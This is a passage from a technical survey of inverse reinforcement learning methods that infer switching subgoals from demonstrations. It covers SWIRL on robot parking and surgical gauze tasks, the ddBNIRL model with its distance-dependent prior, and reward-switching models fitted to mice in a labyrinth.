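| Two goals, first version | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.83 | 1.84 |
| Two goals, second version | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1.76 | 1.83 |
| Two rooms | 1.09 | 0.76 | 1.75 | 1.58 |
| Parking | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Parking, speed hidden | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Acrobot | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Maze | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
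| Pinball | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

In the two-rooms task, the agent collects a reward in the second room and returns to its starting point. The acrobot is a two-link pendulum that has to swing above the horizontal.

Segmenting helped most on tasks that need memory. Without segments, the learners on the two-goal grids got about half the reward. When the car's speed was hidden, the learner couldn't tell whether the car was pulling forward or backing in, and the progress record supplied that information. On ordinary parking and the acrobot, every learner eventually did well.

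The two methods that use segments did about equally well, each earning the higher reward on four of the eight tasks, so the elaborate reward made little difference to the agent's final performance. It seems to have helped the agent learn faster. On the acrobot, the total reward over training was about three times as high with HIRL as with the endpoint model. Some of the published speed figures are doubtful, though, because the figures for HIRL and IRL on the first two-goal grid each match that method's figure for parking to three decimal places.

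The comparison did not include a learner with segments but no memory, so the results do not show how much segments and memory each contributed, except where memory was plainly necessary.

In the parking task, HIRL's advantage depended on the measure. From five demonstrations, HIRL found two intermediate goals, one for positioning the car and one for turning it before reversing. It reached a 60% success rate in about a third of the time-steps that IRL needed, but took only 32% fewer to reach 80%. After 1,250 episodes, HIRL parked successfully 93% of the time, compared with 60% for the baseline and 17% for a classifier that copied the demonstrator's actions. When the speed was hidden, the success rates after 2,000 episodes were 86% for HIRL and less than 10% for the others.

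Copying the demonstrations worked perfectly from five demonstrations when the car's steering had no noise. With noise, copying needed 40 demonstrations to match HIRL's performance after 250 episodes of practice. On the acrobot, copying overtook HIRL after 25 demonstrations when HIRL's practice was limited to 100,000 steps. So which method is better depends on whether demonstrations or practice runs are easier to get.

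The 2019 tests repeated parking and the acrobot. A motion planner generated the demonstrations, which were probably more consistent than a person's would have been. The main findings were:

- With only five demonstrations, SWIRL came within 20% of its best reward on both tasks. Copying needed more than ten times as many demonstrations to compete. SWIRL had 500 practice rollouts for parking and 3,000 for the acrobot.
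- Starting Q-learning from the demonstrations, without segments, barely helped. Experts rarely fail, so the agent had no examples of what to avoid.
- With the car's speed hidden, SWIRL parked successfully 95% of the time after 250,000 steps. Q-learning succeeded less than 10% of the time, and IRL and copying never did.
- Over 100 random sets of demonstrations, the variation in SWIRL's results was smaller than its advantage over the other methods.

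The team also changed the car so that turning right made it accelerate. A policy copied from 100 demonstrations had parked the original car 95% of the time, but it crashed the modified car every time. SWIRL kept its regions and rewards and had 500 rollouts to learn new actions. The performance of its simpler version, which uses the covariance to choose the reward, fell 16%. The regions still described where the car should go, even though the actions to get there had changed. The method would fail if a new obstacle blocked one of the regions.

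### Gauze and a surgical robot

The team then tried SWIRL on a da Vinci surgical robot. In the first task, the robot had to reach for the free edge of a sheet of gauze, grasp it, lift it and pull it flat. An operator gave 15 demonstrations using a keyboard. SWIRL found four segments, which matched these actions. The load on the wrist, the height of the tool and the flatness of the gauze each revealed different transitions, so no single measurement would have been enough to find them all.

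The score added up how uneven the gauze was during the task, so a value closer to zero is better:

| Method | Demonstrations | Practice rollouts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning alone | 0 | 100 | −8,210 |
| Copying, one policy | 15 | 0 | −7,591 |
| Copying, one policy per segment | 15 | 0 | −3,516 |
| SWIRL, starting from the segment policies | 15 | 100 | −3,110 |

Q-learning alone never grasped the gauze. A single copied policy reached the gauze but couldn't grasp it, while separate policies for each segment completed the task. Using separate policies accounts for 91% of SWIRL's improvement over the single copied policy, and it requires no local rewards. When the team removed the copied starting policies, SWIRL completed only the first two steps. The experiment is good evidence for segmentation and much weaker evidence for the inferred rewards. The team didn't give the single copied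 policy 100 practice rollouts, so part of the remaining improvement may come from practice alone.

The second task provides better evidence for the learned rewards. The robot had to move to the start of a line on the gauze and cut along it. In five demonstrations, a person guided the tool along straight lines without cutting. SWIRL split these into two segments, and its reward for the second mainly penalised distance from the line, which a camera measured. After 25 practice episodes, the team tested the robot on lines of different curvatures.

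Copying could not complete the whole task, so the team tested it separately on the two steps. On straight lines, its tracking error was 0.23 cm, about the same as SWIRL's 0.21 cm. On a curve with a radius of 3 cm, copying's error rose to 3.03 cm and SWIRL's to 0.57 cm. A rule to stay near the line still applies on a curve, unlike a rule to move in a particular direction. SWIRL also got worse as the curves tightened, with an error of 2.44 cm at a radius of 1.5 cm. In 15 cutting trials on straight lines and curves, it succeeded 11 times. Two failures came from SWIRL's positioning or tracking, and two happened because the cutting deformed the gauze.

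The transfer from straight lines to curves relied on a camera feature that measured the distance from the line. The reward only had to give this distance a large weight. A reward based on the tool's position alone would have pulled the robot towards where the demonstrated lines ended.

### When motion and goals come apart

The crossing walk on the nine-cell grid (D, E, F, C, B, E, H) shows that the motion can change when the goal does not. The expert goes right twice, then up, left, and down twice. A rule that marks every change of direction would put boundaries at F, C and B, but the subgoal changes only at C, and the turns at F and B are part of the route.

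The clustering phase removes a false boundary only if it appears inconsistently across demonstrations. If every demonstrator walks round the same table, every demonstration bends at the same corner, and the corner becomes a transition region. This may do little harm in robot learning, since a corner on a good route is a reasonable place to aim for, but it misrepresents what the demonstrators wanted.

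Krishnan and colleagues built two tests to show where HIRL has problems. One was a maze with a single route to the exit. Ordinary IRL already revealed that route, and HIRL's extra segments made learning about 60% slower. The other was Pinball, in which the agent tilts a table to guide a ball past obstacles. Every bounce starts a new linear motion, so HIRL found too many segments and learned more slowly than IRL. HIRL's best reward was still higher, at 0.72 compared with 0.42, so even badly placed segments can help an agent reach a distant goal.

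A real change of goal can also leave no trace in the motion. Someone who walks from A to B on the grid, intending to stop there, but decides on arrival to continue to C moves right twice without a break. In robot tasks, the missing evidence is often a change in force or contact. In the circle-cutting recordings, the tool's position alone did not reliably show where the operator re-entered the notch to make the second cut. Adding a hand-labelled feature for whether the gripper held something made the transition much clearer. In *Task segmentation based on transition state clustering for surgical robot assistance*, Yamada, Colan and Davila (2024) segment a surgical training task first by visual features and then by the robot's movements. They use the detected transitions to trigger preset assistance, which reduced completion time and mental workload.

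Willibald and Lee (2025), in *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery*, tested related methods on a simulated robot that approaches a box, pushes it off a table, continues to a turning point and moves back. They did not test SWIRL, but their comparison covers several kinds of evidence for a boundary:

| Evidence used | Steps labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Subgoals and features together (their method) | 89.3% |
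| Features only, including force | 79.5% |
| Changes in force | 77.0% |
| Shape of the path | 73.0% |
| Subgoals only (BNIRL) | 41.8% |

The path alone could not separate the pushing from the movement before and after it. Changes in force revealed the start and end of the pushing but not the turning point, and also produced false boundaries. BNIRL, which uses only goals, did far worse. It assigned most of the demonstration to the final state, because many of the earlier actions also led towards it. This is one simple task, but it suggests that inferred goals alone would not be enough, and that motion and goals work better together.

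Recurring transitions also require demonstrations that follow the same plan. SWIRL assumes that every demonstration succeeds and visits the regions in the same order. If a driver turned back on only some trips, the clustering would discard a real switch. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), which analyses single runs of trained robot policies, notes that TSC typically needs repeated demonstrations. It adds that a detected change may fall partway through a batch of actions the policy issued together, so researchers cannot alter the input at exactly that point.

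### Errors that pass from one phase to the next

Šošić and colleagues object that the method works in isolated stages, each of which passes on only a point estimate, its single best answer with no measure of uncertainty. Suppose a window belongs to one cloud with probability 0.55 and to another with probability 0.45. The algorithm records only the first label. If that label is wrong, the transition may be misplaced, the reward will be based on the wrong centre, and no later stage will correct the label. They also criticise the sliding window as an ad hoc way of using time.

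A joint model can correct such mistakes. Ranchod and colleagues' sampler keeps revising the segments and rewards together, so a boundary that makes the actions hard to explain is likely to move. Windowed SWIRL's practice phase improves the robot's actions for the given regions and rewards, but it never moves the regions, even if the robot keeps failing at one of them.

The team acknowledged in 2019 that it could have combined the first two phases. It kept them separate so that each could use different features. For example, whether the gripper is holding something helps to find a boundary, but distance from a target value of this feature makes a poor reward. Keeping the phases separate also reduces computation, because the method finds the segments only once, whereas Ranchod's sampler keeps rerunning IRL.

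This is a good reason for using different features, but not for discarding the first phase's uncertainty. The first phase could pass on several possible segmentations, with their probabilities, for the later phases to compare. The team named a single probabilistic model of segments, rewards and policy as future work.

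## Adding place and time to subgoal inference, 2018

Šošić and colleagues criticised windowed SWIRL for passing on only a single best answer from each stage. Their model, distance-dependent Bayesian nonparametric IRL (ddBNIRL), infers groups and subgoals together and tracks the uncertainty about both. It extends BNIRL, the 2012 method that gives each decision its own subgoal label, by changing the prior over groupings and the formula for the probability of an action given a subgoal.

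### What BNIRL ignores

BNIRL's prior is exchangeable, so it does not depend on where or when a decision happened. This matters most when predicting an action in a new state, which first requires predicting which subgoal the expert would probably pursue there. Under the Chinese restaurant process, that prediction depends only on how often the expert pursued each subgoal before. If three moves of the crossing walk (D, E, F, C, B, E, H) belong to C and three to H, and η = 1, the predicted subgoal is C with probability 3/7, H with probability 3/7 and a new subgoal with probability 1/7. These probabilities are the same in every cell, whether it is next to C or next to H.

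BNIRL also has trouble telling noise from a change of subgoal. Suppose someone walking to a door takes one step sideways, and this step is 12 times as likely under another subgoal with an equally large group. BNIRL will usually assign the step to the other subgoal, even if the ten steps before it and the ten after it all led to the door. BNIRL can also assign different subgoals to two visits to the same state, even when the expert follows a fixed policy that treats both visits alike.

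### Walls and distant goals

The Boltzmann policy causes a separate problem when BNIRL is used to locate a subgoal. It makes an action more probable when the gaps between Q-values are larger, and these gaps depend on more than how sensible the action is.

In a long corridor where the expert can go left, go right or stay, with a goal reward of 1, γ = 0.9 and β = 1, a step to the right has probability 0.60 if the goal is two cells to the right but only 0.37 if it is 20 cells away, although the step is equally sensible in both cases. If a recording ends before the expert reaches the subgoal, BNIRL will therefore tend to place the subgoal too close to the end of the path.

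Walls have a similar effect. Suppose the expert in the corridor cannot choose to stay. If the goal is in the middle, the expert has to step off and back on, so it collects the reward every other step, for a total of about 5.3. If the goal is at the end, the expert can stay there by pushing against the wall, for a total of 10. A goal at the end therefore gets the same Q-values as a goal in the middle with nearly twice the reward.

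Šošić and colleagues showed both effects on a grid with noisy moves. After a demonstration that went straight up, BNIRL gave high probability to subgoals near the end of the path, along the upper border and even in the corners. They go too far when they add that if the environment carried the agent to the same final state whatever it did, that state would look like a likely subgoal. If actions have no influence on the next state, they all have the same Q-value, however large, and the Boltzmann policy makes them equally likely for every subgoal.

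### Rescaling the Q-values

ddBNIRL rescales the Q-values in each state so that the best action scores 1 and the worst scores 0:

Q•(s, a) = (Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a′)) / (max Q(s, a′) − min Q(s, a′)),

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β Q•(s, a)).

The minimum and maximum are over all actions a′ in state s, with every Q-value computed for subgoal g. If all actions have the same Q-value, the model assigns them equal probability.

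The nine-cell grid shows the difference when the goal reward doubles. In cell E, with the goal at I and β = 1, the probabilities are:

| | Right, down (each) | Stay | Up, left (each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann policy, reward 1 | 35% | 15% | 7% |
| Boltzmann policy, reward 2 | 44% | 9% | 2% |
| Rescaled, reward 1 or 2 | 30% | 18% | 11% |

Under the Boltzmann policy, scaling up the reward makes the expert look more reliable, although the task hasn't changed. The rescaled version gives the same answer for any reward xR + y with x > 0. Under any policy, the expected total reward becomes x times the old total plus y/(1 − γ), the sum of y + γy + γ²y + …. The best policy therefore stays the best, and every Q-value becomes xQ + y/(1 − γ). The term y/(1 − γ) cancels in both subtractions, and x cancels in the division, so Q• does not change.

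Only the scaling part is an improvement. Adding a constant reward to every state leaves the Boltzmann policy's probabilities unchanged, although Šošić and colleagues write that it also distorts the policy.

The rescaling makes β easier to choose. Setting β to log 20, for example, makes the best action 20 times as likely as the worst, whatever the size of the reward. The rescaling also removes the effect of distance in the corridor, where going right, staying and going left score 1, 0.47 and 0 whether the goal is 2 or 20 cells away. With noisy moves, the bias towards walls and nearby goals weakens but may not disappear.

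As a result, ddBNIRL can place a subgoal beyond the end of the recording. After the upward demonstration, it gives substantial probability to cells further along the same line. This is useful if the recording stopped too early. If it stopped because the expert had reached the subgoal, the end of the path is evidence of where the subgoal is, and the user has to restore that evidence by giving nearby subgoals a higher prior probability.

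A drawback is that the scale now depends on the worst action. With β = log 20, an expert in E heading for I is 20 times as likely to go right as to go up. If we add an action that drops the expert into a pit from which it can never reach I, that action has a Q-value of 0, compared with 6.56 for going up and 8.1 for going right. Going up then rises from 0 to 0.81 on the new scale, and going right becomes only 1.8 times as likely as going up, so the expert looks almost indifferent between the two. Under the Boltzmann policy, an extra action never changes the relative probabilities of two others.

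### Groups made of links

For the new prior, Šošić and colleagues used the distance-dependent Chinese restaurant process (ddCRP), which Blei and Frazier (2009), in *Distance Dependent Chinese Restaurant Processes*, had developed for data such as news articles, where neighbours in time tend to belong together. In the ordinary process, each customer chooses a table. In the ddCRP, each customer chooses another customer to sit with:

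P(i links to j) ∝ f(dᵢⱼ) for another item j,

P(i links to itself) ∝ ν.

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance from i to j, f is a function that decreases with distance, and ν controls how likely an item is to link to itself. Items connected by a chain of links, in either direction, form a group. In the crossing, if move 1 links to move 2, move 2 to move 3, and move 3 to itself, moves 1 to 3 form one group. If move 4 links to move 5, move 5 to move 6, and move 6 to itself, moves 4 to 6 form another. Linking move 3 to move 4 instead of to itself merges the two groups. Different sets of links can produce the same grouping, as *A survey of non-exchangeable priors for Bayesian nonparametric models* (2012) points out.

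The ordinary Chinese restaurant process is the special case in which items can link only to earlier items and f is always 1, so the chance of joining a group is proportional to its size. BNIRL is therefore a special case of ddBNIRL, apart from the rescaled Q-values.

Blei and Frazier fitted the ddCRP and the ordinary process to a month of *New York Times* articles and predicted the content of the last three days. The ddCRP, which took time into account, predicted better in almost all the settings they tried, and did best with a window of 14 days. They also compared two samplers on the ordinary process, one that redraws table assignments and one that redraws links. The link sampler got stuck less often because a single new link can move many items at once.

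In the ddCRP, adding an item with no data changes the prior for the other items, which can surprise users. For example, suppose items 1, 2 and 3 are in a row, one unit apart, with links only to earlier items, f(d) = exp(−d) and ν = 0.1. Without item 2, items 1 and 3 share a group with probability 0.58. With item 2 present but unobserved, the probability rises to 0.70, because they can also connect through it. Blei and Frazier defend this with the example of a disease, which is more likely to spread between two cities if a third city lies between them. For a robot, dividing the same room into smaller cells therefore changes the prior, unless the user also adjusts f.

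### Linking states or linking moments

ddBNIRL has two versions. In ddBNIRL-S (for space), the items are states, so every visit to a state has the same subgoal. In ddBNIRL-T (for time), the items are the recorded state-action pairs, and the distance between two of them is the time that separates them. Version T can give the two visits to E in the crossing different subgoals. Version S has to use one subgoal for both, such as I, for which going right and going down are equally good. It can then allow for both moves, but it cannot tell which one comes first.

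Version S needs a distance between states, but the states may have no obvious geometry. Šošić and colleagues use the hitting time, the expected number of steps to get from state i to state j under the best policy for reaching j. Two cells on opposite sides of a wall are far apart by this measure, and the distance along a one-way street depends on the direction. The hitting times take little extra computation because ddBNIRL already has the best policy for each candidate subgoal. The agent receives a penalty of 1 per step until it reaches j, so the expected total penalty equals the hitting time.

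If f falls to zero, distant states cannot link to each other directly. But an expert may approach the same place from opposite ends of a building. Šošić and colleagues therefore suggest adding a small constant:

f(d) = (1 − κ) f₀(d) + κ,

where f₀ falls to zero and κ is between 0 and 1. The constant has to be very small when there are many states. On an open grid of 400 cells with moves in eight directions and f₀(d) = exp(−d), a κ of only 0.01 means that about a third of the links from a central cell to other cells ignore distance.

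The idea of linking states came from the group's earlier work. *A Bayesian Approach to Policy Recognition and State Representation Learning* (2016) also sorted states into groups, but each group shared a table of action probabilities instead of a subgoal. Two cells on opposite sides of a goal require opposite moves, so they would need separate groups in that model, whereas one subgoal covers both. The earlier model could also work without a record of the actions, and ddBNIRL can do so in the same way. When the expert has moved from s to s′, the sampler draws the missing action, weighting each possible action by the probability that it leads to s′ times the probability that the expert would choose it.

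### Redrawing a link

The sampler for ddBNIRL redraws links and averages over the possible subgoals of each group. The likelihood of a group k is

L(k) = Σ P(g) Π P(a | s, g),

where the sum is over candidate subgoals and the product is over the state-action pairs in the group. To update item i, the sampler removes its link, which may split its group in two, and draws a new link with these weights:

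- ν for a link to itself, which leaves the groups as they are;
- f(dᵢⱼ) for a link to an item j already in its group, which also changes nothing;
- f(dᵢⱼ) × L(k and l together) / (L(k) L(l)) for a link that merges i's group k with another group l.

The ratio in the last case compares how well one subgoal explains both groups with how well two separate subgoals do.

The crossing illustrates this in version T. Suppose the sampler has removed the link of move 3, leaving moves 1 to 3 in one group and moves 4 to 6 in another. All nine cells have the same prior probability of being a subgoal. We set β = log 20, f(d) = exp(−d) and ν = 0.1.

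| New link for move 3 | Weight from distance | Likelihood ratio | Product | Chance of being drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 16% |
| Move 1 or 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 82% |
| Move 4, 5 or 6 (merges the groups) | 0.55 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 2% |

Distance alone slightly favours the merger, since moves 2 and 4 are equally close to move 3. But the sampler nearly always rejects the merger because no single subgoal explains all six moves well.

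With the same settings, if the existing groups are moves 2 and 3 and moves 4 to 6, and no other move links to the ambiguous first move, that move is almost nine times as likely to link to the first group as to the second. Under BNIRL, it was about one and a half times as likely to join the wrong group as the right one. Version T is also less likely to separate a sideways step on the way to a door from the steps around it. Those steps can link to it as well, so the sampler can separate it from them only if none of those links remain.

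Each group gets a probability for every possible subgoal. For the last three moves of the crossing, these are 68% for H, 24% for G and 8% for the other cells together. H is a candidate even though the recording contains no action there, whereas BNIRL would have needed a final "stay" in H to consider it. To predict an action, ddBNIRL averages the action probabilities over the subgoals and over many samples of the links. If the expert were in D during this phase and H were the only possible subgoal, going right and going down would be equally likely. Averaging over all the subgoals gives 44% for down and 32% for right, because G makes going down more likely.

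In version S, this works in any state, since unvisited states have links too. Version T produces a separate policy for each phase of the demonstration, so the user has to know which phase the expert is in. It also doesn't learn what triggers the next change. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) trains a neural network to infer the current intention from the history of observations.

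### Computing cost

Like BNIRL, ddBNIRL solves one MDP for each candidate subgoal before sampling and none afterwards. If any cell of a 400-cell grid can be a subgoal, it must solve 400 MDPs. Restricting subgoals to visited states reduces this number but brings back BNIRL's assumption that the expert reached every subgoal.

A sweep of the sampler takes a number of operations that grows with

candidate subgoals × state-action pairs × groups × links.

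Version S has one link per state, and version T has one per state-action pair. With 400 candidates, 100 pairs and three groups, version S needs about 48 million multiplications on the 400-cell grid and version T needs 12 million. These are simple operations, though, whereas Ranchod's sampler must rerun IRL several times to evaluate a single proposal. ddBNIRL also avoids estimating the table of switching probabilities that a hidden Markov model needs.

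The amount of computation can still become a problem when there is more to infer. Willibald and Lee add constraints on a robot's movement to the subgoals, and infer these constraints separately from the intentions to keep the computation manageable.

### When a fixed label is enough

Šošić and colleagues argue that version S is sufficient if the environment doesn't change, the expert is rational and knows the environment, and the recorded state contains everything that affects the expert's decisions. Under these conditions, there is an optimal policy with one action per state. A time-varying label is justified if the expert's reward really changes, or if the expert's decisions depend on something missing from the recorded state. In the second case, an observer sees the expert act differently in the same state for no visible reason.

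The missing information might be a plan the expert chose in advance. If the analyst knows the plan, adding it to the state makes a fixed label sufficient again, so the choice between the versions depends partly on what the analyst could record.

They also claim that version S can reproduce any optimal policy, if necessary by giving every state its own subgoal. This is true on a grid where moves always succeed, because the subgoal can be the next cell, but it can fail when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose action a leads to X or Y with equal probability, b leads to X with probability 0.9 and otherwise to Z, and c leads to Y with probability 0.9 and otherwise to Z. All three are final states. An expert who likes X and Y equally and wants to avoid Z should choose a. But b is better than a for the subgoal X, c is better for Y, and both are better for Z, so no single subgoal makes a the best choice.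 Ranchod and colleagues had found the same weakness in practice, when subgoals could not express "avoid the other cars".

### Tests on grids and random problems

Šošić and colleagues began with Michini and How's 20 by 20 grid, on which the demonstrator visits three subgoals in order. Both versions of ddBNIRL divided the path into three parts with smoother boundaries than BNIRL's. On one part of the route, the demonstrator went round the right-hand end of a wall. The method spread the subgoal's probability over a wide area above the wall, because a subgoal at any cell there would explain the detour. The area had a sharp left edge, since a demonstrator heading further left would have gone round the other end. This spread represents the uncertainty better than a single cell would, because the movement doesn't reveal the exact target.

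The main test of prediction used randomly generated MDPs with 100 states and 10 actions. Each action usually led to one of a few states, and on average, repeating an action in the same state led to the same next state about half the time. Some states had random rewards between 0 and 1, and the rest had none. The expert took the best action 90% of the time and a random worse one otherwise. Each demonstration was 10 steps long, and the methods received only the states. The score was the value lost by following the inferred policy instead of the optimal one, as a fraction of the optimal value, averaged over 100 runs.

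Three of the methods differed in how they used the distances between states:

| Method | Use of distance |
|---|---|
| BNIRL | None |
| BNIRL-EXT, an extended version | Added after inference |
| ddBNIRL-S | Used during inference |

Their results differed clearly, and ddBNIRL-S did best. This supports the criticism that the waypoint method considers place and order too late, after BNIRL has assigned its labels. ddBNIRL-S also beat the other methods when many states had rewards. This is more surprising, because the expert then had no small set of subgoals. Evidently, a few inferred targets were a good enough summary to act on, as they had been in Michini and How's test with a single reward spread over the grid.

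The comparison put the group's earlier policy-recognition model at a disadvantage. That model reduces the data it needs by sharing action probabilities between states, but in these MDPs the generator draws the effects of each action separately for each state. The expert's preference for action 3 in one state is therefore no guide to its preference for action 3 in another. Because the expert had one fixed reward throughout, the test shows how well ddBNIRL-S generalises, but not whether it or version T can detect a change of intention.

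The same random MDPs served to test *active learning*, in which the method chooses the states where it wants to see the expert act. It started with a single state-action pair and then repeatedly asked about the state in which its prediction was least certain. Šošić and colleagues tried three measures of uncertainty:

- the entropy of the predicted action probabilities, which is high when they are spread evenly;
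- how far the probability of the most likely action falls short of 1;
- how small the gap is between the two most likely actions.

These measures can select different states. If the probabilities of three actions are 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01 in one state and 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 in another, the learner asks about the first state when it uses the gap and the second when it uses entropy. Over 200 runs, the learner needed fewer answers to learn the task with any of the three measures than when it asked about random states. The simulated expert could answer in any state immediately. With a physical robot, someone would first have to put the robot in the requested state, which could take more work than giving the demonstrations it saves.

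### Movements of a robot arm

To test changing intentions on real data, Šošić and colleagues recorded eight movement tasks with a KUKA robot arm. Some paths never crossed themselves, so version S could represent them. Others crossed a few times, and the longest had many overlapping strokes that only timing could separate. In one recording of a flower shape, all the strokes had the same speed, and in another the speed alternated. Varying the speed makes the task harder for a method that measures distance by time, because the same interval covers a long piece of a fast stroke and a short piece of a slow one.

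The researchers labelled the subgoals by hand and measured how far the inferred subgoal was from the labelled one at each step. For ddBNIRL-T, the median error was about the width of one grid cell in most tasks. On average, it was more than 70% lower than BNIRL's. The researchers credit the improvement to both the rescaled Q-values and the use of context, but the overall figure doesn't separate their effects.

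Near a switch, people can reasonably disagree about when the old subgoal ended, and a recording can't settle this if the person labeling it has to guess. If two subgoals are 40 cm apart and the method switches five steps later than the label, each of those steps has an error of 40 cm, even if both subgoals are exactly right. These errors would raise the mean considerably, but their size doesn't affect the median as long as they are a minority. The result is therefore good evidence that ddBNIRL-T finds where the arm was heading, but weak evidence that it finds when the switch happened.

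The arm moves in a continuous space, so the researchers had to divide its positions into cells before using the method. Both versions of ddBNIRL need a finite set of states and actions and a known model of how actions change the state to compute the Q-values for each subgoal. Version S also needs these to compute its hitting times. Šošić and colleagues expect Michini's approximations for large and continuous spaces to work for ddBNIRL too, but they left testing this to future work.

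## Switching rewards in animal navigation, from 2022

Neuroscientists want to infer an animal's reward function because it may reveal what motivates the animal and can be compared with brain recordings. Unlike a robotics team, they can't ask the demonstrator what each movement was for or test whether a robot learns from the inferred subgoals. The animal's goals also probably change within a session as it drinks, tires or gets curious. Earlier IRL studies of pigeons, seabirds and worms assumed a single fixed reward, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* points out. Researchers published four methods without that assumption between 2022 and 2025, and tried all of them on the same recordings of mice in a maze.

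### The mouse labyrinth

The recordings come from *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The maze is a tree of corridors with 63 T-junctions and 64 dead ends, or 127 nodes. Twenty mice each had free access to it from a home cage for seven hours in darkness. Ten had gone without water for up to 24 hours and could drink only from a port at one of the dead ends, which released at most one drop every 90 seconds. The other ten had food and water in the cage and got no water from the port. The team excluded one of these ten because it barely entered the maze.

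All the thirsty mice found the port within 2,000 seconds. Late in the night, about 75% of their runs from the entrance to the port followed the shortest route. A mouse that runs to the port and straight back passes the same junctions twice and makes a different move each time. No fixed reward without memory can explain this, as in the crossing walk on the nine-cell grid.

Rosenberg and colleagues sorted the behaviour with simple rules, without IRL. They called a direct path to the port "drink", a direct path to the exit "leave" and everything else "explore". Thirsty mice spent 84% of their time in the maze exploring, and sated mice 95%. An IRL method that finds water, home and exploration has therefore recovered the same three categories, which is a useful check on the method but not yet a new finding about mice.

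### Goal maps with drifting weights

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, build the reward from a few *goal maps*, each of which gives every node a value. The weights on the maps change over time:

rₜ(s) = Σ αₖ(t) uₖ(s), with the sum over goal maps k.

Here uₖ(s) is the value of node s in map k, and αₖ(t) is the weight of that map at step t. Each weight follows a random walk, adding normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to its previous value at each step. A small σ makes the weights drift slowly. The model has no hidden label, so a mouse can be partly seeking water and partly heading home. Over 20 steps, a separate reward for every node at every step would require 2,540 numbers, while two maps and their weights require 294.

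The modelled mouse follows a Boltzmann policy for the current reward and, like the expert in Nguyen and colleagues' switching model, doesn't anticipate changes in its goal. The method solves a separate MDP for each time step. Fitting alternates between improving the maps and improving the weights, holding the other fixed, with penalties for large map values and abrupt changes in weight. Fitting about 4,000 decisions in the labyrinth took 20 minutes on a laptop.

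Ashwood and colleagues first simulated 200 trajectories on a 5×5 grid, using a "home" map, a "water" map and drifting weights. The method recovered the maps and the weights accurately, after adjustment for arbitrary constants and scales. Because they generated the data from the model, the test shows that the fitting works when rewards do drift.

All the trajectories share a single weight curve, so every trip has to follow roughly the same time course. Ashwood and colleagues therefore used a clustering algorithm to select similar trips, 200 from the thirsty mice and 207 from the sated ones. Each mouse had made over a hundred trips, so the thirsty sample is less than a fifth of the thirsty mice's trips.

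They chose the number of maps by held-out log-likelihood, the log-probability that a fitted model gives to trips it did not learn from. Two maps were enough for each group. For the thirsty mice, one map had its main reward at the port and the other at home. The water weight started high and fell, and home became more rewarding than the port after about six seconds. For the sated mice, the two maps were a home map and an "explore" map that rewarded many nodes but not home.

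The thirsty mice had no explore map, although they spent most of their time in the maze exploring. The clustering probably removed most of the exploration, since wandering trips resemble one another less than direct runs do.

### A Markov chain over intentions

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) returned to discrete labels. As in the switched MDP of 2014, the intentions form a hidden Markov chain, and the chance of a switch depends only on the current intention. Zhu and colleagues fit the model with EM, and the computation needed to infer the intentions grows as it does in the 2015 model.

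Their algorithm computes the rewards in a new way. Under a Boltzmann policy with β = 1, the difference between two Q-values equals the difference between the log probabilities of the actions. If a mouse turns left at a junction 60% of the time and right 20% of the time, the Q-value of left is higher by log 3, or 1.10. Suppose the node on the left has a value 0.5 higher than the node on the right, and γ is 0.99. Discounted future value then accounts for 0.495 of the difference, so the immediate reward for turning left must be about 0.60 higher. The algorithm solves equations like this for every node, updates the Q-values and repeats. Unlike a gradient search, it doesn't have to solve a new MDP for each candidate reward.

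This speed depends on a very flexible reward. Each intention has 508 reward values, one for each of four actions at 127 nodes, and some choice of these values can reproduce any action probabilities above zero. Good predictions therefore support the division into intentions, but they are little evidence that the mouse was pursuing a reward.

In the simulated test, an expert crossed a 5×5 grid to a far corner. It had a 30% chance of changing policy whenever it hit a barrier, and a 50% chance of giving up at the eighth step if it had not finished. Zhu and colleagues measured the error in the value of the recovered policies under the true rewards. With two intentions, their switching method had an error of 5.58 for the "goal" policy and 6.39 for the "abandon" policy. Dynamic IRL had a lower error for the "goal" policy, 2.97 with a well-chosen σ, but did poorly on the "abandon" policy. The switching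 method also matched the average probability of having given up at each step.

For the clustered labyrinth trips, Zhu and colleagues chose two intentions for each group using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which favours fit and penalises extra parameters. They named the intentions "thirsty" and "tired" for the thirsty mice, and "exploring" and "tired" for the sated mice. In both groups, the method predicted held-out trips better than dynamic IRL. The margin is probably somewhat inflated, because they started each fit from ten random points and kept the run that did best on the test set.

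Zhu and colleagues also studied nine mice that chose between two water spouts, only one of which gave water at a time. The working spout changed once a mouse was choosing correctly often enough. To give the model some memory, they defined the state as the choices and outcomes of the last three trials, which makes 64 possible states. With longer histories, the model fitted the training data too closely and predicted new sessions worse. Five trials would make 1,024 states, and the data contain only about 5,600 trials.

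The BIC supported either two or three intentions, and they chose three because these were easier to interpret:

- "Exploitation" stays with a spout that has just paid out and leaves one that hasn't.
- "Disengaged" also tends to stay after a success but chooses at random after a failure.
- "Exploration" switches sides whatever happened, usually for a few trials after the working spout has changed.

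The mice chose correctly 86% of the time during exploitation and 64% and 56% of the time during the other two. This is weak support for the names, because exploitation is the best strategy for the task and would score highest whatever the mouse intended. The timing of exploration is better evidence. Mice explored more often at the start of a block when they had been exploiting consistently at the end of the previous one, as one would expect of animals that understood the task and noticed the change.

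### Switches that depend on place and rewards that depend on history

Jingyang Ke and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology developed SWIRL, which adds two dependencies to the Markov chain. The probability of a switch depends on the mouse's location, as in the 2015 model, and the reward can depend on where the mouse has just been. Both make sense because the port stops working after each drink. A mouse that has just drunk should want to leave, and one that is far from the port has probably not drunk for a while, so location stands in for the time since the last drink, which the model doesn't record.

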